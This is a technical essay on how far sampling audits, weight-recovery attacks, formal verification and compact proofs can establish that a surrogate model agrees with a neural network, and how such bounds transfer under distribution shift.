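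Each query falls in one region, so n queries reach at most n regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a flat surface that cuts the input space in two. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the standard count of the resulting regions. If m cuts are in general position, as randomly chosen cuts would be, and there are at least m input dimensions, every combination of on and off occurs, which makes 2^m regions. A layer of 100 such ReLUs on 784 pixels therefore has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ regions. A million queries a second for a year would reach at most one in 40 quadrillion of them.

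This count covers the whole input space, including pixel values that are negative or above the maximum brightness, while real images occupy only part of that space. The regions within the valid range are hard to count. Serra and colleagues counted them exactly for trained MNIST networks, but these networks had only 22 hidden units and so at most 4.2 million regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting regions is computationally hard in general.

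On real data, queries come close to the limit of one new region each. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded the on-off patterns of image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Once the networks were large enough, almost every image had a region to itself. Random inputs from a ball around the origin shared regions much more often, and the number of regions they reached was less than a fifth of the number of inputs. An audit on 10,000 test images therefore probably reaches close to 10,000 regions of the network, once each. One query is not enough to determine the network's behavior in the rest of a region, since a linear function of an MNIST image's 784 pixels has 785 unknown coefficients.

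Still, having many regions does not prove that many queries are necessary. The 10³⁰ regions of the network with 100 ReLUs are not independent, because fewer than 80,000 weights and biases determine them all. Jagielski and colleagues developed an attack that uses this fact to copy networks with one hidden layer. It searches for inputs where a ReLU switches, measures how the slope of the output changes there, and uses the change to calculate that unit's weights. For this network, the attack needs on the order of 78,400 queries, which is the number of inputs times the number of hidden units. Their copies agreed with the originals on all the test samples.

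The same attack would fail on F. Its 30 first-layer units switch on and off all over the input space, but they affect the output only through the second-layer ReLU, which is off everywhere outside the box. The tester can therefore detect a switch only by querying points inside the box.

### Networks that nobody designed to hide anything

A reasonable objection is that the theorem has little bearing on the networks people actually use. Someone designed F to be hard to find, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce errors on data, and there is no reason to expect that to produce a detector for one combination of ten pixels.

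The objection is right about the theorem, which is a worst-case result. It proves that some networks of a given size need p^k queries, and says nothing about how often training produces one. There is also evidence that trained networks are much simpler than they could be. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions that MNIST networks form on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The number started at about half the square of the number of neurons, changed little during training and never grew exponentially, even though deep networks can have exponentially many regions. (Their "surprisingly few" is relative to that maximum. It is consistent with 10³⁰ regions in the full 784-dimensional space.)

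Successful extraction attacks also support this conclusion, even though they start from strong assumptions. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) lists them: the target is a fully connected ReLU network, the attacker knows its architecture and may submit any input, and the network returns its complete raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Even under these assumptions, the stated goal is only for the copy to be within a small relative error of the original with high probability, which is closer to a statistical claim than to functional equivalence as defined here.

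The tester can infer agreement everywhere from agreement on Q only by knowing that f and g belong to a class of models in which no two members agree on Q but differ elsewhere. The assumption that training doesn't produce hidden boxes roughly describes such a class. It may well be true, but the audit is no evidence for it. A clean audit of 10,000 inputs changes the odds between f and f′ by less than one part in 10²⁰, because a clean result was almost certain with either network. Any confidence that the target is not like f′ must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of its training, an inspection of its weights, or a justified limit on how fast its outputs can change between neighbouring inputs.

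One natural form of the assumption is that every unit in a trained network switches on or off often enough for a tester to notice. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, checked this on networks trained in the ordinary way to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The networks had 20 layers with 256 units in each hidden layer, and test accuracies of 94.7% and 84.8%. On random inputs, some units were almost always on and others almost always off, and the probability of the rarer state shrank exponentially with depth. The polynomial query count claimed for an earlier attack depended on the assumption that an attacker could find switching points for every unit. When Ito and colleagues collected a million such points, the share belonging to each unit in the tenth layer was roughly proportional to the probability that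 two random inputs would leave it in different states. So the adaptive search rarely found switching points for the units that random sampling would also miss.

The improved attack treats a unit that is almost always on as permanently on, instead of trying to observe it switch, and infers its effect from the next layer. The resulting surrogate matches the original nearly perfectly on random inputs, because the unit stays on with overwhelming probability, but it may be wrong wherever the unit switches off.

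The experiment shows that training can produce units whose behaviour depends on a set of inputs too small to sample, so a tester has to establish that a given network has none. It does not show that ordinary networks contain hidden boxes. Earlier extraction studies had found such units to be rare or absent, and twenty layers is deep for a network of this type. The inputs were also random noise, not images of digits or clothes, and a unit can switch without changing the label.

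The objection also considers only the network, when a claim of agreement is equally about the surrogate. Two ordinary models can differ in places that nobody tried to hide. Suppose f takes two inputs between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. Its boundary is a diagonal line. A decision tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If the tree divides x₁ into s equal strips and places the best threshold for x₂ in each, the two models disagree on two small triangles per strip, which add up to a share of

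1/(4s)

of all inputs. With 2,500 strips the disagreement rate is 0.01%, at which a clean audit of 10,000 inputs would be unsurprising. Adding strips brings the rate as close to zero as anyone likes, but no finite tree of this kind matches f everywhere.

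## What assumptions and proofs add to sampling

The network f′ differs from f only inside a tiny box, where one score rises sharply and falls back within two brightness levels. A tester who knew that neither model's scores could change so abruptly could rule out f′.

### Smoothness and a grid of queries

Write h(x) = f(x) − g(x) for the difference between the two models' scores for one label, and suppose that for any two inputs x and y

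|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the difference can change per unit of distance.

If every input value lies between 0 and 1, the tester can divide the input space into cubes of side r and run both models at the centre of each. The centres form a grid of spacing r. In d dimensions, the points of a cube farthest from its centre are the corners, at distance r√d/2. If |h| is at most η at every centre, then for every x

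|h(x)| ≤ η + L·r·√d/2.

This is a universal claim, up to a tolerance, and it needs no input distribution or confidence level. The difficulty is the number of grid points. Suppose L is 1, h is zero at every centre, and the tester wants to prove that |h| never exceeds 0.05. Then r can be at most 0.1/√d, so the grid needs at least 10√d cubes along each axis.

| Inputs (d) | Cubes along each axis | Queries |
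| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 784 | 280 | 4 × 10¹⁹¹⁸ |

For a network with two inputs, 225 queries on a grid prove agreement everywhere to within 0.05. The same number of random queries without a disagreement would show only that the disagreement rate is at most 1.3%, with 95% confidence. With ten inputs, querying the whole grid would take 36 years at a million queries a second. With 784 inputs, it would take more queries than trying every possible 784-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels.

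Arranging the queries better does not help much. If some point x* is more than 0.05 from every query, h could be zero at all the queries and still exceed 0.05 at x*, by rising towards it in a cone of slope 1. To rule this out, every point must lie within 0.05 of a query. A ball of that radius in 784 dimensions fills about 10⁻¹⁶⁷³ of the input space, so any arrangement needs at least 10¹⁶⁷³ queries.

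Even a successful grid proves only that the surrogate's scores are close to the network's, not that their labels always match. If every score differs by at most 0.05, the labels must match wherever the network's best score leads the next by more than 0.1, but they may differ where the lead is smaller.

The tester cannot get L from the queries. The steepest slope between pairs of sampled inputs is only a lower bound on L, and the argument needs an upper bound. If f and g gave identical scores on all 10,000 audit inputs, every measured slope of h would be zero. If the tester then took L to be 0, it would follow that the models are identical everywhere, but f′ would almost certainly have produced the same evidence.

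The weights give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. ReLUs never increase distances. The product of the layers' norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, and adding the constants for f and g gives one for h.

This bound is valid but usually far too large. If f and g each have three layers, each with a norm of 5, the constant for h is 125 + 125 = 250, and the grid for two inputs grows from 225 points to 12.5 million. The calculation assumes that some direction gets the maximum stretch in every layer and that f and g change in opposite directions, but a good surrogate mostly changes in the same direction as its network. An ordinary decision tree has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at every threshold.

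### Recovering a network of known structure

Smoothness leaves so many possible functions that only a dense set of queries can exclude them. A narrower assumption can require far fewer queries. If f and g are both linear functions of 784 pixels, then h is also linear and has 785 coefficients. The tester can query the all-black image and the 784 images with a single white pixel. If h is zero on all 785, every coefficient is zero and the models agree on every possible image. Without the linearity assumption, an audit of 785 random inputs that found no disagreement would only bound the disagreement rate at 0.38%.

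Researchers have extended this idea to ReLU networks, where the unknown coefficients are the weights. The attack of Jagielski and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, described earlier, was the first of a series. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how other researchers extended it to deeper networks. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries, but their method took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved this problem in 2024. All of these attacks needed the network's raw output, and their inventors regarded returning only the label as a defence.

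Chen and colleagues then showed that labels alone can be enough to extract a network. Their method keeps the other assumptions listed earlier, such as a known architecture and 64-bit arithmetic, and works only on networks with a single output and two possible labels. It recovers the output up to a constant positive factor, which cannot be determined from labels. They extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on one processor core. But the theoretical number of queries doubles with each additional hidden unit, so the method does not scale to wide networks.

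*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini and others, claimed to avoid this exponential running time. As Ito and colleagues describe the attack, it starts with two inputs that get different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the decision boundary, where the label changes. Within one linear region the boundary is flat, so the attacker can follow it in a straight line. The boundary bends where a ReLU switches on or off. Several bends caused by the same unit determine its weights up to a scale factor, and a further step finds their sign. Once the attacker knows the first layer, the same procedure recovers each later layer in turn.

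Ito and colleagues dispute that the number of queries grows only polynomially, because the attacker has to find bends for every unit, including those described earlier that almost never switch. Missing a unit that is almost always off does little harm, since it contributes nothing to later layers while it is off. But missing a unit that is almost always on introduces errors in everything after it, which can stop the attack.

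Label-only recovery also leaves some of the function undetermined. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that adding the same function to every logit changes no label, so the labels cannot determine the logits. That paper scores its recovered networks by the share of matching labels under a stated input distribution. This tests a supposedly exact copy with an audit like the one in the running example, and any stronger conclusion rests on the assumptions of the attack. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) aims instead to bound the largest output error, calculating the bound from the errors in the recovered weights.

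Most of the original assumptions remain. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to drop the requirement to know the architecture, which Daniely and Granot had already dropped in 2023 for networks with one hidden layer. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time attacks also depend on high-precision arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks, and do not apply to that paper's larger convolutional networks, which compute in 16 bits.

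### Proof from the weights

Someone who already has the weights of both models does not need to recover them and can try to prove agreement directly. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two definitions. Two networks are ε-equivalent over a region R of the input space if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in R,

where the bars stand for some chosen measure of the size of the difference between the outputs. They are top-1 equivalent over R if they give the same label to every x in R. If R is the whole input space, top-1 equivalence is the universal claim about labels in the running example.

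Checking either property is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether the two networks agree everywhere in R is such a question, because one input where they disagree proves the answer is "no", and running both networks on it confirms the disagreement. A "yes" answer has no obvious short proof. "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP can be translated into this one, so a method that always answered it quickly would solve all of them quickly.

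The difficulty arises because networks can evaluate any logical formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". Let f output 1 when its inputs satisfy a given formula and 0 otherwise, and let g always output 0. Then f and g agree everywhere exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to rule out, and nobody knows a method that always avoids something like an exhaustive search. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Earlier researchers had proved completeness for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for top-1 equivalence.

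This is a worst-case statement, and verifiers can often settle particular cases. A verifier gives both models the same input and calculates a range that contains every value each unit can take as that input varies over the region. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the region is linear there, so it causes no difficulty. When the input can have either sign, the verifier encloses the ReLU's output in a slightly larger, simpler set. If the final range for the difference between the models' outputs lies within the tolerance, the verifier has proved that they agree to within that tolerance throughout the region. Otherwise, it can split the region, or treat the "on" and "off" cases of a unit separately, and try again. The splitting can take exponentially long, so a verifier may run out of time without an answer.

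Calculating a range for each model separately ignores the fact that both models receive the same input. Let f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 1.9x, for x between 0 and 1. The output of f lies between 0 and 2, and the output of g between 0 and 1.9. From these ranges alone, f(x) − g(x) could be anything from −1.9 to 2. But for any given x the difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

Differential verification avoids this loss by also tracking the difference through the layers. If a and b are the values entering a layer in f and g, and the layer's weight matrices are W and V, the difference after multiplication is

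Wa − Vb = W(a − b) + (W − V)b,

plus any difference in the biases. Both terms are small if the models have similar weights and their values have stayed close so far. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier.

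The method suits a pruned or retrained copy of a network, which has the same number of layers and similar weights. A decision tree doesn't share its network's internal structure, but each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box in the input space and gives one label throughout it. To prove that the tree in the running example matches its network everywhere, a verifier would have to show that f gives each leaf's label throughout that leaf's box. The proof would involve only one network, but the boxes are large, and f's decision boundary would have to coincide exactly with the tree's.

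The same obstacle affects any proof of top-1 equivalence. If the region contains part of f's decision boundary, even a tiny difference in scores can change a label there. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking this difference does not help prove top-1 equivalence, and argued that the limitation is fundamental. They proposed requiring the same label only where the original network is confident. For this weaker property, their tool certified 327% more test cases than α,β-CROWN.

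### Circuits verified around given images

Hadad and colleagues used verification to choose circuits as well as to check them. Their search starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layers to the first. It sets a component's output to zero if the remaining circuit still passes a test of agreement with the full network. They compared two versions of the test. The sampling version ran the circuit and the network on three images of the same class. The verified version required a proof that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other throughout a small neighbourhood of those images, in which every pixel may change independently by up to a fixed amount.

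They did this for about 100 sets of images on each of four datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, simulated runway images from which a network estimates values for steering an aircraft on the ground. The three images in each TaxiNet set had no class, but the network's error on them had to be small. They then used the verifier to check whether each sampled circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the same neighbourhood.

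| Dataset | Components in network | Change allowed per pixel | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled / verified | Average time, sampled / verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

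(The paper counts 31 components for MNIST, but the layer widths it lists add up to 34.)

All the verified circuits passed, which was guaranteed because the search removed a component only after the verifier had proved that the circuit would still pass. Their size is more informative. On average, they had only between one and three more components than the circuits found by sampling, though finding them took much longer. The comparison also puts sampling at a disadvantage, because the sampling version tested only the three unaltered images. Adding some randomly altered copies would have taken little extra computation and might have produced more robust circuits.

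The neighbourhoods are tiny parts of the input space but far too large to test exhaustively. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, a change of 0.01 allows each pixel at least three values, which makes at least 10³⁷⁴ images around each digit. The change allowed for traffic signs is smaller than one brightness step, so their neighbourhoods contain no ordinary 8-bit image except the original, and the failures occur on inputs that a normal image file could not store.

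Larger neighbourhoods needed larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues allowed MNIST pixels to change by 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the verified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 34 components on average. Circuits this large are easier to guarantee but explain much less about the network.

The pass rates also depend on the definition of agreement. For the three image classifiers, the main test compared only the score for the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 or 5 logits, so a verified circuit could still give a different label if it raised the score of another class. On MNIST, 73% of the sampled circuits passed an alternative test that required them to keep at least half of the network's lead over the runner-up, and 6% passed one that limited the error in all ten scores.

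A further experiment kept the images fixed and varied the values that replace the missing components, over a range taken from what the full network would compute in the neighbourhood. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits chosen with fixed replacement values (zeros or averages) stayed within the tolerance for the whole range, depending on the dataset and the kind of value. All the circuits chosen with a verifier stayed within it, though the search took an hour and a half on CIFAR-10.

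Regions this small have almost no probability under D, so proving agreement on them leaves the bound on the disagreement rate essentially unchanged. A proof over a much larger region could lower the bound if the tester sampled only outside that region. Suppose a verifier had proved agreement on a region that contains 90% of inputs drawn from D. An ordinary clean audit of 10,000 inputs would still give a bound of 0.03%, because only about 1,000 would fall outside the region, where any disagreements must be. If the tester discarded inputs from the proven region and collected 10,000 from outside it, a clean result would limit the disagreement rate outside the region to 0.03% and the overall rate to 0.003%.

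### Compact proofs

General verifiers work mechanically from a network's weights, regardless of what the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one single-head attention layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

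Their theorems give lower bounds on the network's accuracy over all possible sequences, each equally likely. For this task, they also bound how often the network agrees with a surrogate. Let the surrogate g be the one-line program "return the largest number". Since g is always correct, the network's error rate equals its disagreement rate with g.

The researchers could run each network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) sequences. That gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Their shorter proofs used the mechanism they had found in the weights. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to.

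One of these proofs reduces the number of cases by considering only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Attention produces a weighted average of its inputs, so if the network gives the right answer for every such sequence that can be made from the numbers in a more varied sequence, it must also give the right answer for the more varied one.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed, average | Operations |
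| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only the simple sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers together | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also approximate the attention scores by one pattern | 67.5% | 2²² |

Checking only the simple sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than checking all sequences, and proves that the network disagrees with the one-line program on at most 4.7% of inputs. The true rate is 0.08%. A random sample of 10,000 sequences with eight disagreements would have given an upper bound of 0.14% at 95% confidence. Sampling gives a tighter bound here, but the proof's bound is certain, and the proof shows which facts about the weights are responsible for the accuracy.

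The shorter proofs gave weaker bounds because of small errors that the explanation did not cover. The attention from one number to another depends on a product of four matrices. In the trained networks, the main pattern in this product, "larger numbers get more attention", has a strength of about 7,800, and the next strongest has a strength of about 13, so dropping everything but the main pattern changes the product very little. But multiplying out the full matrices is one of the computations a short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, each simplification left a small error, and the proof had to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

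A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, because most of them cancel, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 10. Proving that the errors cancel requires a reason why they do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that for much of the noise in neural networks no short reason exists. In a related test, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were the same length.

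### Proofs for larger models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends compact proofs to small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. It reports that a better explanation of the mechanism gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs.

For language models, errors that build up across layers remain the main obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to turn a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activity of many layers from one set of features, into a proof. If layer l can magnify an incoming error by at most K, then

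error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l.

If K is 2 and each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the final error is 41, more than 4,000 times the error of one layer. In experiments on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the crosscoders gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

Some researchers instead certify narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, over a limited neighbourhood of an input. *BlockCert* (2025) describes certificates for single transformer blocks and a way to combine them. However, the combined certificate summarises measurements from running the reassembled model, so it has the same limits as sampling.

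In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the model to make it easier to verify. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation layers, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and adjusted how those programs feed into the rest of the model. The final circuit has three connections and agrees with a simple symbolic rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

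Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would have been enough to establish that agreement. The proof adds a guarantee about continuous changes to the model's last internal state. From there to the logits, the model is linear. If u and v are the weight vectors for the two quotation marks, changing every coordinate by at most ε can reduce the gap between their logits by at most

ε × (the sum of the absolute values of u − v).

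The answer is therefore safe whenever the gap is larger than this. It was safe on every prompt for changes of up to 0.015.

The guarantee covers the circuit that Somani built, not the model as trained. Earlier attempts to extract small circuits from the model repeatedly produced circuits that were nearly exact but made errors on prompts outside the data used to find them. For a version of the task with brackets instead of quotation marks, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. Somani also reports that the verified circuit fails on an input outside the list of 1,280 prompts.

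Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified transcoders and sparse autoencoders as replacements for layers of existing language models, mainly GPT-2. Both reconstruct a layer's internal state from a small number of active features. For each layer, they collected the internal states produced by rewording a sentence with synonyms, and formed the smallest convex set containing them. A verifier then computed an upper bound on the replacement's largest error in that set, and a search for large errors gave a lower bound.

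At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified limit for the autoencoder was below 1 in every coordinate, about as much as rewording can change the state itself. Both limits rose with depth, so the replacements were less accurate at later layers, and loose bounds don't explain the whole increase. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's error set as part of the training objective reduced its verified limit by about 90%.

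These guarantees still apply to one layer at a time, and only to states between those the researchers had collected. They would cover the whole model only if every state that one block can produce lay inside the set that Ladner and Althoff verified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, that set was about five times too small.

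## How far a bound survives a change of inputs

An audit bounds the disagreement rate only for the distribution P that the tester sampled, but users often run a surrogate on inputs from a different distribution Q. This change is called a distribution shift. It leaves the disagreement set E unchanged, but the probability that an input falls in E changes from P(E) to Q(E). In the running example, the audit puts P(E) below 0.03%, but nobody has measured Q(E). The audit still bounds Q(E) if the tester knows how far apart P and Q are.

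### Transfer rules

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of a single input x. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the number of times more common x is in use than in the audit. If this ratio never exceeds some number B, then

Q(E) = Σ Q(x) = Σ w(x) P(x) ≤ B · P(E), summed over all x in E.

If no input is more than 100 times as common in use as in the audit, the 0.03% bound becomes 3%.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. E is one such set, so

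Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV.

At a distance of 0.1, the bound is 10.03%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* proves the same rule for false alarms, which limits how often a detector of AI-written text would flag work by human writers from a different population.

The chi-squared divergence measures how much the density ratio varies:

χ² = Σ P(x) (w(x) − 1)² = Σ P(x) w(x)² − 1, summed over all inputs.

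It limits Q(E) through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. Splitting each term w(x)P(x) into w(x)√P(x) times √P(x) gives

Q(E) ≤ √( Σ P(x) w(x)² ) · √P(E) = √( (1 + χ²) · P(E) ).

With a divergence of 99, this is the square root of 100 × 0.0003, or about 17%.

A ratio cap of 100 implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, but the cap gives a much lower bound than that divergence limit does. The divergence is a kind of average, so even with a limit of 99, a set as rare as E can be about 575 times as common under Q, provided that the ratio stays low elsewhere.

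All these rules hold wherever E lies, so the transferred bound keeps its 95% confidence. They differ in how much a larger audit helps:

| Assumed shift | Bound on Q(E), 10,000 clean inputs from P | With a million clean inputs from P | Clean inputs from Q that would do as well as the 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density ratio at most 100 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 99 |
| Total variation distance 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 29 |
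| Chi-squared divergence 99 | 17% | 1.7% | 16 |

Under the total variation rule, no audit, however large, can bring the bound below 10%, because the shift might move a tenth of the probability into E. As the last column shows, after any of these shifts, an audit of 10,000 inputs guarantees no more than a clean audit of 99 or fewer inputs from the shifted distribution.

The best rule depends on the shift. In the earlier example, one review in 5,000 is in Spanish and the two models disagree on exactly those reviews. Suppose one in ten of a shop's reviews is in Spanish and nothing else changes. The largest ratio is 500, which gives a bound of 15%. The chi-squared divergence is about 50, which gives 12%. The total variation distance is just under 0.1, which gives 10.0%. The models actually disagree on 10% of the shop's reviews. For a shop with only Spanish reviews, all three rules give bounds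 above 100%.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a Cauchy–Schwarz type argument to derive another rule, based on the Hellinger distance. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. The rule requires no knowledge of a model's internals, and the paper applies it to networks that classify ImageNet photographs. At a distance of 0.1, the rule turns a bound of 0.03% on P into a bound of 2.5% on the new distribution. More data from P would lower the second bound, but not below 2.0%.

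### Inputs the audit could not have drawn

Suppose 5% of the inputs in use are of a kind that has zero probability under P. The density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are then infinite, but the tester can still bound Q(E) by splitting it into two parts. If the ratio is at most 100 on the inputs that P covers, the disagreements there make up at most 3% of Q. The tester has to count the uncovered 5% in full, so Q(E) is at most 8%. A larger audit under P can reduce the 3% but not the 5%, because it never tests the uncovered inputs.

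This can happen with ordinary models. The two decision trees for invoices passed the same audit, one by testing for euros and the other by testing for German suppliers. If the company takes on a French supplier who bills in euros, the trees will label that supplier's invoices differently, so at least one tree will no longer match the network, and the audit contains no evidence about which one.

A method for bounding a surrogate's error should give no finite bound for inputs that its calibration data don't cover. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested such a method on surrogates of a physics simulator (not of a neural network) that predicts how fast instabilities grow at the edge of the plasma in a fusion reactor. Vakhshouri put an interval around each of the surrogate's predictions, wide enough to contain the simulator's answer 90% of the time,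 and then moved to plasma shapes outside the range used for training and calibration. When the calibration cases were reweighted to resemble the new ones, the intervals became infinitely wide for 99.7% of the new cases. Without reweighting, the intervals still contained the simulator's answer 85.3% of the time, down from 90.1%. The surrogate therefore worked fairly well on the new shapes, though the calibration data could not have guaranteed this.

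Missing coverage can be hard to notice. When Vakhshouri tested the surrogate on data from a real reactor, DIII-D, all the summary quantities, such as size and field strength, were within the training range, but the pressure was more concentrated towards the centre of the plasma than in nearly all the training cases. A check of the summary quantities would have passed this case. Five separately trained copies of the surrogate revealed the problem by giving conflicting predictions.

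If the difference between the two models' scores varies smoothly with the input, a bound on its average size under P can sometimes be extended to Q. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn P into Q. If the difference in scores has Lipschitz constant L, its average size under Q exceeds its average size under P by at most L times this distance. A camera that makes every photograph slightly brighter might produce only images that P never contained, but the Wasserstein distance would be small. Like the proof from a grid of queries, this rule needs a usable upper bound on L, and it limits differences in scores, not in labels.

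### Why someone usually has to assume the size of the shift

All these rules need a number for the distance between P and Q. Without further assumptions, we can't get that number by comparing samples from both.

Suppose the inputs are strings of 64 bits, and someone has picked half of all possible strings at random. P is uniform over that half. Q is either identical to P or uniform over the other half, so the total variation distance between them is either 0 or 1. A tester who draws 10,000 strings from each distribution will almost certainly see 20,000 different random-looking strings in both cases. Only a repeated string could help tell the cases apart, and the chance of getting one is less than one in ten billion.

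Samples can show that a shift is large. *Two Conformal Constructions* proves that when a rule guesses which of two distributions, P or Q, produced an input, its two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. If a classifier guesses correctly for 75% of new inputs drawn equally from both, the distance is at least 0.5. A classifier that does no better than chance does not show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might exist. The paper therefore requires a justified upper limit on the distance, and warns that a small sample from the new population cannot supply one for documents in general. Weber and colleagues let the user choose the distance. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow either a chosen distance or an estimate with a stated confidence level.

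The size of a shift is easier to estimate when its form is known. If P and Q differ only in their mix of languages, the density ratio for each language is its share of Q divided by its share of P, and counting the reviews in each language is enough to estimate it. This assumes that Spanish reviews, for example, have the same distribution in the audit as in the shop, which might be false if the shop sells different products from those reviewed in the audit.

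### What fresh inputs can repair

A tester who can draw from Q does not need a transfer rule. If f and g agree on 10,000 fresh inputs from Q, the 0.03% bound applies to Q directly, however much P differs from Q. Checking agreement takes less work than measuring accuracy on new data because nobody has to supply correct labels.

One audit can cover several uses if the tester knows them in advance. Suppose the tester draws each input from P or Q with equal probability. The mixture gives every input at least half the probability that either P or Q gives it, so the density ratio of each to the mixture is at most 2. If an audit of 10,000 inputs from the mixture finds no disagreements, it bounds the disagreement rate at 0.06% for both P and Q. With ten possible uses in equal shares, the bound is 0.3% for each.

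Small samples are less reliable. Vakhshouri recalibrated the intervals 200 times, each time using a different draw of 30 simulations of the new plasma shapes. On average, the new intervals contained the right answer 90.3% of the time, as intended, but in the worst 5% of draws they contained it 82% of the time or less. In a surrogate's audit, if the surrogate agrees with the network on all 30 inputs drawn from Q, the bound on their disagreement rate is 9.5%.

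*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested certificates under a shift in inputs, using classifiers that route requests to an assistant and answer only when they seem reliable. Each certificate stated that at least 90% of the answers given would be right. When out-of-scope requests, which belong to none of the known categories, rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of the answers were right.

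Priye and colleagues then resampled the calibration data to match the new mix of requests. With the true density ratios, 93.5% of answers were right, but the classifiers answered only 45.5% of requests. With ratios estimated from data, they answered 68.7% of requests, but 86.7% of answers were right, which is below the certified level. Estimated ratios may therefore improve performance without being accurate enough to support a guarantee.

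A second kind of shift was worse. The researchers kept the requests the same but made some confident right answers wrong, as if the correct labels had changed. Comparing old and new requests could not reveal this shift because they were identical. At 5% severity, new labels restored the share of right answers to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, no certificate was possible. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

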